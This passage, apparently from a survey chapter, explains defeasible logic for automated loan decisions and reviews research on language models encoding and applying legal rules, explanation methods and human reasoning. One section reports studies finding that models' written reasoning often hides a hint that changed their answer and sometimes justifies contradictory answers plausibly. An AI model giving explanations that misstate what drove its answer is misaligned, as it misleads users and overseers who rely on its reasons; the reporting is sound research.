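Some decisions don't depend on the priorities. If the file contains only *stable_income*, no rule for approval applies, so no ranking can produce one. If it contains only *stable_income* and *low_debt*, no ranking can prevent an approval, because every opposing rule is discarded. If an approval is wrong because a default was missing from the file, it has to be corrected by adding the default to the file.

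Changing the priorities can establish a conclusion if a chain of rules leads to it from the facts, nothing certain contradicts any step, and the chain never uses both a statement and its negation. Ranking each rule in the chain above all its opponents is then enough. Governatori and colleagues prove a similar result, but their formal condition misses some contradictions. Suppose p needs both a and b, a follows from x or from y, and b needs both ¬x and ¬y. Their condition is met, yet no priorities can establish p, because every way of proving a contradicts something b needs.

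In general, deciding whether new priorities can change a conclusion is NP-complete. Governatori and colleagues prove this by translating the 3-SAT problem into rules. The problem is to decide whether the letters in a set of clauses such as "x or y or not z" can be made true or false so that every clause has at least one true member. For each letter, the theory contains the rules ⇒ x and ⇒ ¬x, so ranking one above the other amounts to choosing whether x is true. The remaining rules ensure that some ranking makes a certain conclusion fail exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

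The lender can therefore check a proposed correction easily, but finding one may be hard. Checking takes one run of a linear-time algorithm with the new priorities. To find a correction, a program could try every ranking. The lending policy has two rules for approval and three against, which makes six pairs. Each pair can be ranked one way, the other way or not at all, so there are at most 3⁶ = 729 possibilities, which a computer can try quickly. With forty such pairs there would be about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, and nobody knows a method that avoids such a search in every case. In practice, the trace that answers "why not?" often includes the priority responsible.

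The correction r1 > r2 also affects other applicants, because the program now approves everybody who has a stable income, low debt and a default. If the lender meant to excuse only this applicant's default, perhaps because a bank caused it by mistake, the lender needs a new rule with a narrower condition.

Two corrections can also give the same result now but behave differently when rules are added later. In another example by Governatori and colleagues, two rules for p each beat a different one of two rules against it. To obtain ¬p, one can rank one opposing rule above both rules for p, or reverse each of the two priorities. If someone later adds a rule that defeats that top-ranked rule, the first correction has to be redone, while the second needs only one more priority. The lender can at least rerun its past files after each change, which takes little computation, and review every decision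 that comes out differently.

### Language models as translators

Encoding by hand is slow, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. Horner and colleagues tested eight, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 22 short passages of the telecommunications code that deal with complaints. The prompt gave step-by-step instructions and three worked examples.

To score each passage, they checked whether the rules covered everything in it. They also checked, in order, whether each rule was valid in form, correct in meaning, right about obligation or permission, correct in its conditions and sensibly named. A rule that failed one of these five checks also failed all the later ones, so a rule that turned a permission into an obligation earned two points out of five. An incomplete set of rules lost half its score, so a set with the four permissions to close a complaint but not the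 ban could earn at most 0.5.

They also compared the output with an expert's encoding of 52 rules. A generated rule counted as a full match if its conditions and its conclusion had the same meaning as the expert's:

| Set-up | Rules produced | Full matches | Share of the expert's rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o after extra training on 44 other passages | 45 | 36 | 69% |
| o3 with the prompt alone | 57 | 36 | 69% |
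| GPT-4o with all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 56% |

These numbers somewhat understate the models' performance. The comparison pairs rules one to one, so a model that correctly splits one rule into several loses points. The expert also left out a duty the company owes to customers who ask for urgent treatment, so the models that included it lost points.

Typical errors were joining conditions with "and" where the law has "or", adding needless conditions, and inventing statements unrelated to the text. The models also seldom reused names. Where the expert always wrote `resolvable15Days`, a model might write `resolveIn15Days` in one rule and `cannotResolveIn15Days` in another. If the lender's rules used *stable_income* in r1 and *income_stable* in r3, no single entry in the file could satisfy both. Giving the models a list of the names they had already used led to more reuse, but often in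 the wrong places.

The task left out priorities because they occurred too rarely in the passages, so the study does not measure how well models translate the part of the logic that settles exceptions.

The models labelled every statement correctly as an obligation, permission or prohibition, but they may be less accurate on other texts. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) translated 443 rules from a university's policies, and its system classified 86.9 per cent of them correctly. The system's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.81 to 0.37 on 200 clauses from leases. Leases grant permissions with the phrase "shall be entitled", which the system did not recognise as permission.

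*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes priorities. Its system receives guidelines, a scenario and a claim, and decides whether the claim follows, is contradicted or is left open. A language model picks out the relevant guidelines and writes facts, rules and overrides for the ErgoAI reasoner. A script repairs the syntax, ErgoAI compiles the program, and the system discards every line that doesn't compile. ErgoAI then answers queries, and the language model uses the program and the answers to choose one of the three labels.

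They tested six models on contracts, US tax law, clinical trials and the rules of Dungeons & Dragons, after rewriting the claims to contain negations, conditions or exceptions. Accuracy averaged 4.4 percentage points above that of the best ordinary prompt. The weaker models gained most. On contracts, Mistral 7B rose from 45.2 to 53.4 per cent, while DeepSeek R1 went from 70.1 to 70.2. On clinical trials, DeepSeek R1 scored 73.5 per cent with the logic program and 76.0 per cent without it.

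The design has two weaknesses for explanation. First, the language model makes the final choice, so a derivation in ErgoAI may not be the reason for the answer. Second, discarding a line that fails to compile can change the encoded law. If r2 failed to compile, the lender's program would approve applicants with defaults, and its trace would not show that a rule was missing.

One program that Nananukul and colleagues print mistranslates a clause of the tax code about a stepfather or stepmother. The generated rule instead relates a person to a sibling of that person's parent, which describes an uncle or aunt. The program also gives priority to a rule called `exception_rule`, but no rule in it has that label. A derivation from this program would cite the right clause for a relationship that the clause does not mention.

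### Rules that steer a robot

Rules can also fail at the point where they meet the world. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, wrote about a dozen laws in defeasible deontic logic for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The central ones are an exception and its priority:

```
R2:  cube        ⇒O  ¬in_centre
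R4:  green_sign  ⇒P  in_centre

R4 > R2
```

A yellow sign means the robot must first take the cube to a check-in cell. The sign then turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre. Before each push, a trained model predicts where the candidate pushes would leave the cube. The reasoner treats these predicted positions as facts and applies the laws to them, and the planner drops pushes that would break a law.

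In 400 runs, the cube kept out of forbidden cells 64.7 per cent of the time, 5.9 times as often as when the planner did not take the laws into account. But the robot reached its goal in only 66.2 per cent of runs, compared with 99.8 per cent without the laws. Reasoning about the laws took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push.

When the planner received the cube's true position instead of a prediction, compliance rose to 93 per cent, so most violations came from false facts. The predictions were off by 3.1 centimetres on average, in cells 13.3 centimetres wide. Adding a 4-centimetre safety margin raised compliance to 88.7 per cent. Another law obliges the robot to move the cube out of the centre if it gets there. It took effect 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre, and the reasoner had applied the law correctly to a wrong position.

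The meaning of *in_centre* is also ambiguous. It could refer to the cube's midpoint or to any part of the cube, and to its whole path or only to where it comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under each reading of R2, and compliance ranged from 65.5 to 97.8 per cent.

Their system logs the rule, facts and verdict for each decision. By comparing the log with the true positions in the simulator, they could separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning. A lender can do something similar by checking a sample of its files against the original documents.

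### Checking the step from text to rules

A defeasible reasoner's trace faithfully records how the given rules and facts led to the conclusion. It contains no evidence that the rules match the text they came from, so that must be checked separately.

Compiling the program is the easiest check and the weakest, because a program that runs may still encode a different rule from the law, as *Law And Order* (2026), a paper on formalising tax law, points out. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), language models produced 3,000 translations into classical logic, of which 1,712 were well formed but only 692 were correct. The paper's own check applies fixed rules of meaning instead of asking a model, and it agreed with the reference answer on 99.7 per cent of the translations. Statutes are harder to check, because lawyers may disagree about what the reference answer should be.

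Others use a second language model as the judge. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compares the formal statements with the source sentences and looks for inventions, mistranslations and omissions. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), one model drafts a scenario, rules and facts from an article of the EU's data protection law, and four others score the scenario, the format, the logic and the law from 0 to 100. Drafts with an average score above 70 go to human reviewers.

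A draft that scored 40 for law, the most important score, and 85 for everything else would still pass with an average of 73.75, so the human review is essential. Nguyen and colleagues found that most failures came from how the models had simplified the law, not from faulty logic. The models handled plain triggering conditions well but had trouble with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and violations by omission.

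Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine recent language models formalise ten provisions of EU law. They compared the results with each other in pairs, so they needed no reference encoding. Another model first matched the concepts in the different versions. A solver then searched for every combination of facts on which two versions gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs that shared enough concepts to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. Sharing more concepts hardly made agreement more likely.

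A model then turned selected disagreements into short stories for a lawyer to judge. One concerns a system, sold to police forces, that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' rules treated it as a prohibited practice under the EU's AI Act, and four treated it as lawful. They differed over an exception for law enforcement. Four models encoded it as a separate exception, and four as one that applies only to lawfully acquired data. Commentators on the Act disagree about the same clause. Each of the eight encodings would have produced a clean trace, with no sign that the clause could be read another way.

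The method finds only points on which the models disagree. For a provision on unfair contract terms, Kimi K2.5 required two conditions where either was enough, and comparison with other models revealed the error. But Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 had also both treated a typical example of a term that nobody negotiated as the definition of such a term. Comparing those two could not reveal this mistake, and Vernie and Grabmair found it by checking the rules against the directive.

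## How does a rule trace compare with explanations of statistical models?

Instead of writing rules, a lender could fit a statistical model to its old loan files and repayment records, then use it to predict whether new applicants will repay. Nobody would then have to decide whether a guarantor outweighs a default, because the fitting procedure would determine that from the data. But it would be harder to explain to applicants why they were refused.

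### One refusal, two explanations

Under the written policy, the applicant with a stable income, low debt and a recent default is refused, with this derivation: r2 applies, r2 outranks r1, and r3 fails because there is no guarantor. A derivation is a complete reason for an answer even if a program recovers it after computing the answer, because the logic defines a correct answer as one that has a derivation.

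Now suppose a neural network scores applicants from 0 to 100, the lender approves scores of 50 or more, and this applicant scores 32. The network computes the score by multiplying and adding thousands of fitted numbers. A printout of those steps would show exactly how it did so, but would be useless to the applicant. People therefore construct a separate explanation after the score is computed.

One common method, SHAP, gives every feature of the file a score. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint result among the players who produced it. The method reveals the facts one at a time, notes how much the model's average output changes at each step, and averages the changes over every possible order. Suppose the network's average outputs are these:

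```
nothing known              50
stable income              62
low debt                   56
recent default             20
income and debt            74
income and default         26
debt and default           20
income, debt and default   32
```

The three facts can be added in six orders. In two of them the default comes first and lowers the score from 50 to 20, a change of −30. In one order it follows only the income (62 to 26, or −36), and in another it follows only the low debt (56 to 20, or −36). In the remaining two it comes last (74 to 32, or −42). The average change is −36. The same calculation gives +12 for the income and +6 for the low debt, and adding all three averages to the starting score gives the final score: 50 + 12 + 6 − 36 = 32.

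The scores correctly show the applicant that the default lowered the result. They don't show that a guarantor would help, because the file contains no guarantor to score. The lender can find out exactly what the network would give with a guarantor by adding one to the file and running it again, but somebody has to think of trying this. The scores also don't show how the facts combine. A simpler model that added 12, 6 and −36 to 50 would get the same scores for this applicant, but with the default unknown it would give 68, while the network gives 74.

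Another method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the file, runs the network on each, and fits a short weighted sum as a simpler model that imitates the results. The weights serve as the explanation. The simpler model is only meant to be accurate for files similar to this applicant's, so its predictions can be wrong for very different files.

### When the model writes its own reasons

A language model can decide on the loan and also write a paragraph explaining the decision. This paragraph resembles a rule trace more than a list of feature scores does, because it can mention the default, the missing guarantor and the policy. But these factors may not have produced the decision. The model's output might have depended on the applicant's postcode even though the explanation cites the default.

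In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

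Also in 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints, by asking models whether one thing was larger than another and then asking the reverse. Some models gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13 per cent of question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode did it on only 0.04 per cent. The two experiments measure different things, so the second result doesn't contradict the first. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may perform differently.

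A defeasible reasoner's derivation must include the fact its answer depended on, because without that fact it would fail the proof conditions. A display of the derivation may omit other things, such as attackers, but a program can restore those from the theory.

### Repairing rules and learning patterns

Exact answers and easy repairs are the best reasons to prefer rules. Suppose the lender decides to excuse defaults that a bank caused by mistake. It adds one rule and one priority:

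```
r7:  stable_income, low_debt, bank_error  ⇒  approve

r7 > r2
```

Every file without *bank_error* keeps its old result, because r7 is discarded in those files. The lender can know this without testing any files. To make the same correction in a neural network, the lender would have to collect or invent training examples and retrain it, which can change any applicant's score.

Rules also leave better records than statistical models. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, lists six kinds of information that an auditor needs to reconstruct an automated decision, including the context, the logic and any human override. Rule engines supply five of the six by design, lacking only a tamper-proof record of the order of events. Systems that combine a model with rules supply some of the six, and models alone supply very few. These ratings are Solozobov's own judgement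 and are not based on measurements.

The best reason to prefer fitted models is that many patterns are hard to write as rules. No one can list rules that distinguish a forged payslip from a genuine one by its pixels, or a worried email from an angry one by its words. Even in a tidy loan file, repayment may depend on dozens of weak signals. A model can use all of them, while a policy author would have to notice each one and rank it against the others.

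The two approaches also combine well. A fitted model can read the bank statements and estimate whether the income is stable, and the rules can then use that estimate. The simulated robot arm worked this way. The explanation is exact from *stable_income* to the conclusion, but the model's estimate of *stable_income* remains opaque. The connection between the model and the rules needs care. Solozobov describes a fraud check in which a model scores a transaction at 0.72, just under the 0.75 threshold for human review, so the transaction passes. If it turns out to be fraudulent, the investigator must ask whether the score or the threshold was wrong, so the record must contain both.

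### Must a good predictor be opaque?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. She reasoned that an explanation of an opaque model can never be wholly faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She also called the trade-off between accuracy and readability largely a myth for data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of previous offences.

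Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences, learned from data, predicted rearrest about as accurately. Such a list resembles ranked defeasible rules. The first rule that applies determines the prediction, so the order of the list serves as the superiority relation.

In *A Qualitative Investigation of the Degree of Explainability of Defeasible Argumentation*, Rizzo and Longo retell the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had treated these patients more intensively, so fewer of them had died. Anyone reading the rule "asthma, therefore lower risk" would question it, but the same pattern could go unnoticed in a neural network with high accuracy.

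Rudin's critics answer her first point well by arguing that an explanation can be useful without matching the model everywhere. A LIME explanation exposed a bad image classifier by showing that it had labelled a husky as a wolf because there was snow in the background. Rudin's second point applies only to data whose features already mean something to people, which excludes photographs and free text. In 2022 Andrew Bell and colleagues questioned an assumption behind the whole dispute, that supposedly readable models are easier to understand. In their tests, people sometimes understood opaque models with explanations just as well.

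Rudin's argument remains strong for loan files, where most features have names. A lender that prefers an opaque model should at least be able to show that the model predicts repayment better than a short list of rules learned from the same files.

### Networks that get the answers without the rules

Accuracy and sound reasons can come apart, and Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, measured by how much. They trained neural networks on a made-up welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. A pensioner qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

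- having reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men
- having paid at least four of the last five contributions
- being the patient's spouse
- not being absent from the UK
- having less than £3,000 in capital
- living less than 50 miles away if the patient is staying in hospital, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient

The researchers had written the rules, so they knew the correct answer to every case and the reason for it. They hid the 12 relevant features among 52 irrelevant ones.

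In the ordinary training data, ineligible people usually failed several conditions at once. A network could therefore reach 98.95 per cent accuracy while knowing only four of the six conditions. To catch this, the researchers built special tests in which everyone met all the conditions except possibly one. They also built a second kind of training data, in which every ineligible person failed exactly one condition. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of networks with one hidden layer:

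| Training data | Ordinary test | Test with single failures | Age and sex condition | Distance condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 single-failure cases | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.4 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 single-failure cases | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

The first network scored nearly perfectly on the ordinary test but did no better than chance on the distance condition. Better training data mostly fixed the problem, but creating it required someone who already knew the six conditions. With 2,400 cases, the better data also lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by almost three points.

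Steging and colleagues then asked whether SHAP could have revealed the flaw. It could for the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, because the patient's type and sex were missing from the twenty most influential features. For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, SHAP ranked type and distance highly, as it should for a sound network, but the network got only 64.44 per cent of the distance cases right. It was using the right features in the wrong way, which a list of influential features cannot show.

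A rule trace would work better here because it shows how the features combine. The trace for a refusal would include a rule such as "in-patient and 50 miles or more away, therefore not eligible". If an encoder had swapped the two halves of the condition, a reader who knew the law could see the mistake in the rule.

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), the same group repeated the test on real law by encoding the Dutch rules on when a person must repair damage. These rules have ten yes-or-no features and therefore 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98 to 99 per cent on the ordinary test. The researchers then varied only whether the act was imputable, meaning that the law attributes it to the person, for example because of fault. Accuracy was still 91 to 94 per cent, but always answering "yes" would score 87.5 per cent, because the act is imputable in seven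 out of eight of these test cases.

When the act was not imputable, the network with three hidden layers usually predicted a duty to repair anyway. The paper gives this error rate as 87.5 per cent, but the accuracy it reports for the same network implies about 68 per cent. Either figure means that the network mostly ignored the condition.

These experiments favour rules in one respect, because someone had already written down the correct ones. A lender that fits a model has no such rules to check it against. The networks were also small, and the work dates from 2021, so the results are weak evidence of how a large modern model would perform. The method can still be used on other models. Anyone who knows a condition that a model should respect can build cases in which only that condition varies, then count the model's mistakes.

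### A doctor's rules against fitted models

Rules do best against fitted models when there is little data to fit. *An Investigation of Argumentation Theory for the Prediction of Survival in Elderly* (Rizzo, Majnaric and colleagues, 2018) used records of only 93 patients, with 51 measurements for each, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, and whether the patient was alive five years later. A clinician wrote down what each measurement suggests about the risk of death, which measurements rule out others, and which take precedence, such as high blood pressure over age.

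The program collected the rules that applied to a patient, removed those that other rules defeated, and predicted whichever outcome more of the remaining rules supported. If there was a tie, it predicted death. Its accuracy and the share of positive cases it caught were similar to those of decision trees trained on the same data. But the researchers had already found that the trees could not predict well from so few patients, so the trees were a weak baseline.

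A second study, *A Comparative Study of Defeasible Argumentation and Non-monotonic Fuzzy Reasoning* (2018), used the same patients to compare the rules with fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. The argument-based method predicted better. Both methods started from the clinician's knowledge, so the result concerns how to combine rules and doesn't show whether rules predict better than models learned from data.

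Rizzo and Longo work through the whole calculation for one of these patients, a woman of 60 to whom fourteen rules apply. Her high blood pressure defeats the rule that her age means low risk. Her low insulin defeats the rule about her waist-to-hip ratio, so that rule can no longer defeat the one about her body mass index. So far the explanation works like a trace. But the last step averages the conclusions of the surviving rules, which range from "no risk" to "extremely high risk". The average gives no reason why one rule should outweigh another. In defeasible logic, somebody would have had to state that as a priority.

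Rizzo and Longo judged the argument-based version easier to explain than the fuzzy one. They based this judgment on their own comparison of properties such as whether a person could follow every step, and did not ask any clinicians to use the two systems.

### Can language models reason defeasibly themselves?

A lender might give its policy to a language model as plain text and let the model apply it, including its exceptions. Several recent benchmarks test this skill by comparing models' answers with answers fixed in advance.

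Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics, which are general statements such as "birds fly" that allow exceptions. The models had to answer yes or no. On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 and an early GPT-4 93.5. Code Llama 34B scored 6.5 per cent, below the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

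Asking for step-by-step reasoning often made the answers worse. Among models that scored above 75 per cent without it, accuracy fell by 11 points on average, although one version of GPT-4o gained 17. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three models. Sometimes a model treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", and sometimes it reasoned sensibly at each step and then gave an answer that conflicted with those steps.

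The answer key came from expert judgements in the literature, and a program that followed defeasible logic exactly would not get full marks. In one pattern, the expected answer is that Mary is not an adult, because adults have driving licences and she has none. In defeasible logic, a rule leads only from its conditions to its conclusion, so nothing follows about Mary's age. In another pattern, the rule about penguins automatically overrides the rule about birds, whereas defeasible logic needs a stated priority. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times.

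Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, tested whether language models can tell how a new fact affects a conclusion. Given that cats sleep in trees and that a "Wumox" is a cat, for example, a model had to judge whether a further fact makes it more likely, less likely or neither that Wumoxes sleep in trees. Learning that cheetahs are cats that do not sleep in trees weakens the conclusion, and learning that dogs do not sleep in trees should not change it. The best of twelve models reached an overall F1 score of about 0.64. Models were better at recognising support than exceptions, and often relied on general knowledge instead of the statements in the question.

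#### Withdrawing a conclusion

A lender may receive a document after it has formed a view, so a reasoner must also be able to change its answer. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using conversations that reveal one fact at a time. The conversations used invented words so that models could not rely on remembered facts, such as those about penguins, and a program worked out the correct answer after every turn.

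Most models were far more accurate when new evidence supported their current answer than when it contradicted it. On reasoning with default rules, GPT-5.1 was right about 97 per cent of the time when a new fact supported its answer, but only 3.5 per cent of the time when a new fact defeated it. Models did better on inheritance, where a property passes from a category to its members. GPT-5.1's gap between the two kinds of evidence there was 25 percentage points.

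The researchers also asked each model whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened the conclusion. In cases where a fact defeated its conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly answered "weakened" 95.4 per cent of the time but got the conclusion right only 20.3 per cent of the time. So a model can describe the effect of a fact accurately and still give an answer that ignores it. The descriptions can also depend on the order of the questions. Gemma-4-31B's rate of correct descriptions fell from 97.0 to 26.4 per cent when the researchers asked about the effect before the conclusion. A user who treats such a description as an explanation may therefore get a different one if the questions are reordered.

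Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 points between supporting and contrary evidence without its thinking mode, and less than one point with it. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but still had a gap of 67 points. These were the only two configurations with reasoning switched on, which is too few to show how much reasoning helps in general, and models newer than GPT-5.1 are now available.

#### Finding what defeated an argument

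*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model could produce a rule trace. It combines a generator for problems in ASPIC+, the argumentation framework described earlier, with a program that computes the correct answers. The study tested 18 models from the Gemma, GPT-OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on 1,440 problems of twelve kinds. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 82.4 per cent of the problems completely, compared with 62.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 45.0 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The study did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, and Google has since released a newer generation of Gemini.

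One of the twelve kinds of problem matches the refused applicant's "why not?" and requires the model to find where the support for a claim breaks down and which arguments are responsible. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 57.5 per cent of these completely, although its average score for partly correct answers was 93.6 out of 100. It usually found most of the explanation but missed or added something. In a refusal letter, the missing part could be an obstacle that the applicant still has to remove.

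The same model solved 92.9 per cent of problems that require comparing arguments by their last rules, as defeasible logic does, and 71.8 per cent of those that require comparing them by their weakest link. Deveci and colleagues generated the two sets separately, so differences between the problems may explain part of the gap.

They also used the checking program to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, rewarding it for correct solutions. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. Most of the gain came on tasks that require changing the theory, such as adding an argument that defeats a claim, where success rose from 24.4 to 80.0 per cent. On tasks that require analysing the theory as it stands, which include explaining a decision, success rose only from 16.4 to 26.6 per cent.

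#### Choosing an exception

*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) scores models with the same version of defeasible logic as the lender's policy, with ambiguity blocking and team defeat. Its problems come from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes do. In most of them, the model must supply a fact or rule that has been removed, so that a lost conclusion follows again. In the hardest, an observation contradicts a conclusion, and the model must add an exception that withdraws only that conclusion. A program recomputes what follows from the edited theory, so any edit that works counts as correct.

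The version of 26 October 2026 has a new title and new results, which replace those of the first version. Six models attempted 336 problems, each under two styles of prompt:

| Model | Solved, direct prompt | Solved, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 336 | 336 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 336 | 336 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 306 | 244 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 133 | 336 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 273 | 38 |
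| Kimi-K2.6 | 205 | 99 |

The low scores mostly reflect the form of the answers. Of the 1,054 failures, 652 broke the required format and 366 hit the length limit. Only 36 were valid answers that failed to solve the problem. In ArgGYM, by contrast, almost no failures on analysis tasks were correct answers in the wrong layout. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those in the table.

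Perfect scores mean less than they seem to, because simple programs with no language model also solved all 336 problems. They could do so by exempting only the individual in the observation. If a penguin turns out not to fly, the checker accepts an exception for that penguin alone, though the next penguin would need its own. An exception for all birds would be too broad, because it would also block the conclusion that other birds fly. When Cooper and colleagues deliberately tried 36 exceptions that were too broad, 34 removed conclusions that should have stayed, and the checker rejected all 34.

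They are now building problems in which an exception must cover the right group of cases. A model asked to repair a lender's policy would need the same ability. After one wrongful refusal, it should propose a rule that covers every default caused by a bank's mistake, rather than excusing that one applicant by name or ignoring defaults altogether.

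## Do people reason the way the logic does?

Benchmarks for language models treat the formal answer as correct, but loan applicants might draw a different conclusion from the same rules. A correct trace would then look like a mistake to them. Researchers have compared human judgements with formal theories of reasoning, but mostly with theories related to defeasible logic rather than defeasible logic itself, so the implications for defeasible logic have to be worked out case by case.

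### Conflicts that a priority settles

*Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* (Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, 2014) reports an online experiment on a system by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor. Like defeasible logic, the system has strict rules, defeasible rules and priorities, but its priorities can also be conclusions that people argue about. Of the 366 people who started the experiment, 199 failed an English test and 6 dropped out. The remaining 161 each read one of eight short texts.

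In one text, a politician says in a TV debate that the people of a region would be poorer if it became independent. A financial expert then presents a scientific document showing that they would not. The formal theory ranks the expert above the politician, so the expert's side wins. An extended version adds newer research that disputes the document, and the theory then favours neither side. Three other pairs of texts, about a weather forecast, a used car and a romance, follow the same plan. Readers could side with the first speaker, side with the second, or answer that they could not determine who was right (all figures in per cent):

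| Text | Base: first | Base: second | Base: cannot determine | Extended: first | Extended: second | Extended: cannot determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 5.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 15.8 | 21.1 | 63.2 |
| Politics | 5.3 | 63.2 | 31.6 | 21.1 | 10.5 | 68.4 |
| Used car | 0.0 | 68.2 | 31.8 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| Romance | 12.5 | 68.8 | 18.8 | 48.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 |

The theory predicts "second" for every base text and "cannot determine" for every extended one. The most common answer matched the prediction in seven of eight cases. But only 16 to 25 people read each text, and many did not take a side even where the priority determined the answer.

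Cerutti and colleagues attribute the deviations to readers' prior knowledge. The weather and car texts have the same formal structure, yet undecided readers of the base versions gave different reasons. Most of those who read the car text said they lacked information, while most of those who read the weather text gave reasons specific to forecasting, such as "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate."

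Readers also rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the second speaker was more trustworthy. The median was 6.5 for the car text and 2 for the romance text, although these base texts are also formally identical. Most readers of the romance text still sided with the second speaker. They reached the theory's answer without accepting its reason, so a trace citing the priority would not have described their thinking.

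In the extended romance text, almost half of readers sided with the first speaker, perhaps because the subject is too personal for them to suspend judgement. But this was also the only text that added a reason for the opposite priority, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the structure.

The politics text bears on how a logic should treat ambiguity. One way to write the extended version in defeasible logic is:

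```
q1:  politician_says                 ⇒  poorer
q2:  expert_says, document_reliable  ⇒  ¬poorer
q3:  document                        ⇒  document_reliable
q4:  newer_research                  ⇒  ¬document_reliable

q2 > q1
```

Rules q3 and q4 block each other, so the standard, ambiguity-blocking logic discards q2 and concludes *poorer*, which is the politician's claim. A propagating logic draws no conclusion. Of the 19 readers, 13 could not determine who was right and 4 sided with the politician, so most agreed with the propagating logic. This is weak evidence for propagation, because 6 of the 19 readers of the base version were also undecided, even though nothing in that version was ambiguous.

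### Conflicts without a stated priority

Many researchers in artificial intelligence assumed that people handle rules with exceptions effortlessly. Ford (2005) disputes this in *On Using Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning to Inform Artificial Systems*, partly based on experiments that she and the logician David Billington published in 2000. They gave students problems about invented plants and animals, so nobody could answer from memory.

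Problems without a conflict were easy. Told that all zillos are small and that small plants usually grow in deserts, all 19 students concluded that a particular zillo probably grows in a desert. Problems with a conflict were much harder. On those with the same structure as the example of birds and penguins, only 7 of 19 students in one study and 2 of 12 in another gave the expected answer, that the individual lacks the property.

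That answer assumes that information about the narrower category wins, but without a stated priority, defeasible logic would draw no conclusion. Ford lists unwillingness to draw a conclusion among nine faulty influences on people's reasoning, while granting that it may be reasonable. Under defeasible logic, it is the correct response when no priority is stated.

Most of the other eight are mistakes under any theory. Some students counted the arguments on each side, including arguments that did not exist. Others preferred shorter chains of rules, preferred longer ones, or forgot a premise. Some gave extra weight to any argument containing the word "all". Similarly, the strict rule s1 and r1 block each other in the logic for the applicant with the student account, though a reader may expect s1 to win. Ford agrees with the logic here, because a chain with one uncertain step does not become stronger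 when its other step is certain.

A minority reasoned well. They saw that birds might usually fly even if no penguin does, so the general rule is weak evidence about penguins. Ford tested this insight by asking whether it is possible that none of Jim's friends are Fred's friends, if all of Jim's friends are Tom's and Tom's friends are usually Fred's. It is possible, but only 4 of 17 undergraduates answered both this and a companion question correctly, compared with 7 of 10 postgraduates and academics. People who got both right also handled the conflicts more consistently.

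The students who gave the expected answer compared how strongly each argument supported its conclusion, rather than appealing to the narrower category as such. An explanation consisting only of "the penguin rule outranks the bird rule" would therefore leave out the reason that made sense to them. Whoever wrote the priority can add that reason in a sentence.

### Objections that lose

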